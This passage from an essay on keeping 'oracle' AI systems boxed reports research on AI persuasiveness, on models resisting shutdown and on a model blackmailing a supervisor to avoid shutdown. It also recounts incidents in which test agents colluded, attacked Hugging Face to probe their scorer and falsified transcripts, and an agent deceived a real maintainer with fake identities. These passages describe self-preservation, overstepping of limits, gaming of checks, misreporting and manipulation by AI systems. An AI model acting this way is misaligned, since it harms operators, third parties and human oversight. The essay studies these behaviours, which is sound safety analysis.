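|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The shifts are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within their own experiment. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them and suggestions of what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

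The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Operators could easily impose similar limits on an oracle, though it might still be as persuasive as an elite debater.

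False claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes earlier experiments in which how rich in facts the replies were affected persuasion more than the model's size or how closely it tailored its messages to each person, although studies of tailoring have had mixed results. An oracle might therefore not need to know much about its operator to persuade her.

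The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is more reassuring about politics than about a boxed AI, because an operator has to be convinced only once to open the box.

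These results show what the models can do when told to persuade, but not whether they would choose to. The people they persuaded were online survey participants with no special training and little reason to resist. An operator who expected manipulation might be harder to persuade, though knowing more about an issue didn't protect people much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

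### Orders to shut down

An AI that wanted to keep running could try to persuade its operators not to switch it off, or ignore an order to shut down. Thorstad describes a test for such resistance by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

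Those figures depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance dropped to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they explained that the order applied even if it interrupted the current task, and to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind then clarified the order further. By Thorstad's account, all three models it tested stopped resisting once the team explained how to let the shutdown happen. They also stopped resisting when told that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. This information should have increased resistance in a model that valued its own survival, but a model that cared only about getting the problems solved might have accepted it, because its replacement could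 finish the work.

The results therefore suggest that most of the models were trying to finish an assigned task under unclear orders. Bengio and colleagues similarly read them as cases of systems with incomplete objectives resisting shutdown. Thorstad adds that the test covered only one task, in which resisting did no significant harm, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. He concludes that the study gives little support to fears of catastrophe. That seems right, but operators still have a practical problem if they discover that an order was unclear only after the system has ignored it.

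Thorstad also describes an experiment with Anthropic's Claude 4 in which the model's behavior is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. The model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat could have been a strategy for staying switched on. But a secret affair and a deadline are also familiar plot elements, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may simply have continued the story in the obvious way. The blackmail alone can't show which explanation is correct.

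### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

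The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve this way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

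The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. They could already produce the required proof without solving their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining it that way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, and by METR's account, the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the proof they already had.

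The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and they discussed that restriction at length. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Yet of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for several hours, more than 90% joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, also mentions an agent that judged another's activity malicious and refused to take part.

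Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others, by running experiments likely to ruin their own tasks or by ending their runs early to send back information about the scorer. Other agents pressured reluctant ones, often by arguing that the scorer would fail them anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, and whenever the agents explained why they wanted to alter transcripts, the reason they gave was to fool the scorer, not people.

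About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. Most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyberattacks turned off. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. One LessWrong reader criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms.

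METR's investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour. If earlier training had rewarded agents for passing tests by any route, the agents learned what OpenAI rewarded, and the reward was at fault. If training had rewarded only legitimate solutions, inner misalignment would be a better explanation. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, but not whether this earned them higher rewards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour.

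### An incident in a British test

Two weeks after the attack, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents acting against real people during one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of those attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer of the project to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

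| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

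AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. The institute hadn't told them not to deceive people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In effect, it was relying on the agents' preferences to limit what they did with their access.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had never seen a clearer case of an agent engaging in sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically asked to.

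The institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the person was real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

### Which explanation fits?

Unclear instructions explain most of the resistance to shutdown, but they are a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack, where the agents understood the restriction and spent days looking for ways around it. Confusion may still have contributed, because an agent that joined the message board received assignments from other agents and could have treated them as legitimate instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The British test falls between these two cases, since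 AISI had left out an obvious prohibition but hadn't suggested deceiving anyone.

Imitation of human text could explain why the agents reacted with excitement when they found one another and wrote about helping their peers, and why one of them cited fairness in its reasoning as grounds for sacrificing its own run. It is less clear why imitation alone would keep hundreds of agents working for days on the details of a scoring program. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning could show how much each stage contributed, but neither METR nor AISI reports such a comparison.

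An instrumental goal best explains the agents' choice of target. They sought information, wider access and one another's help because they expected these to improve their scores. Impossible tasks are particularly dangerous because, if honest work and a failed attempt to cheat both score zero, trying to escape or otherwise cheat is worthwhile at any chance of success. An agent that expects the scorer to disqualify it anyway also has nothing to lose by cheating.

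The sacrifices don't fit a simple drive for survival, though, or a goal of raising only the agent's own score. An agent with no hope of passing lost nothing by ending its run, but it also gained nothing, so it needed some other reason to help, perhaps a habit of cooperation from training. When several oracles supply parts of an answer, the low-bandwidth design relies on each one caring only about its own question. Agents that sacrifice their own runs to help their peers might complete one another's dangerous messages even if the rewards gave them no reason to.

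Testing conditions partly explain both incidents. The agents had difficult or impossible tasks that called for breaking into systems, and the usual filters were off. OpenAI also ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some for several days. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, so these rates are not reliable estimates for ordinary use. But the agents targeted real companies and people, who would have been at risk even if an agent believed the exercise was fictional. An oracle that mistook a real operator for part of a test would be just as dangerous to release.

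The agents in these incidents also differed from oracles in ways that probably matter. They had tools and could take many actions before anyone reviewed them. Nobody had trained them on rewards for unread answers or with consequence-invariant methods, so their behaviour can't show what those designs would produce. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on therapy conversations is a closer comparison, because it could only write a single reply. It still learned to manipulate the few readers who would reward manipulation.
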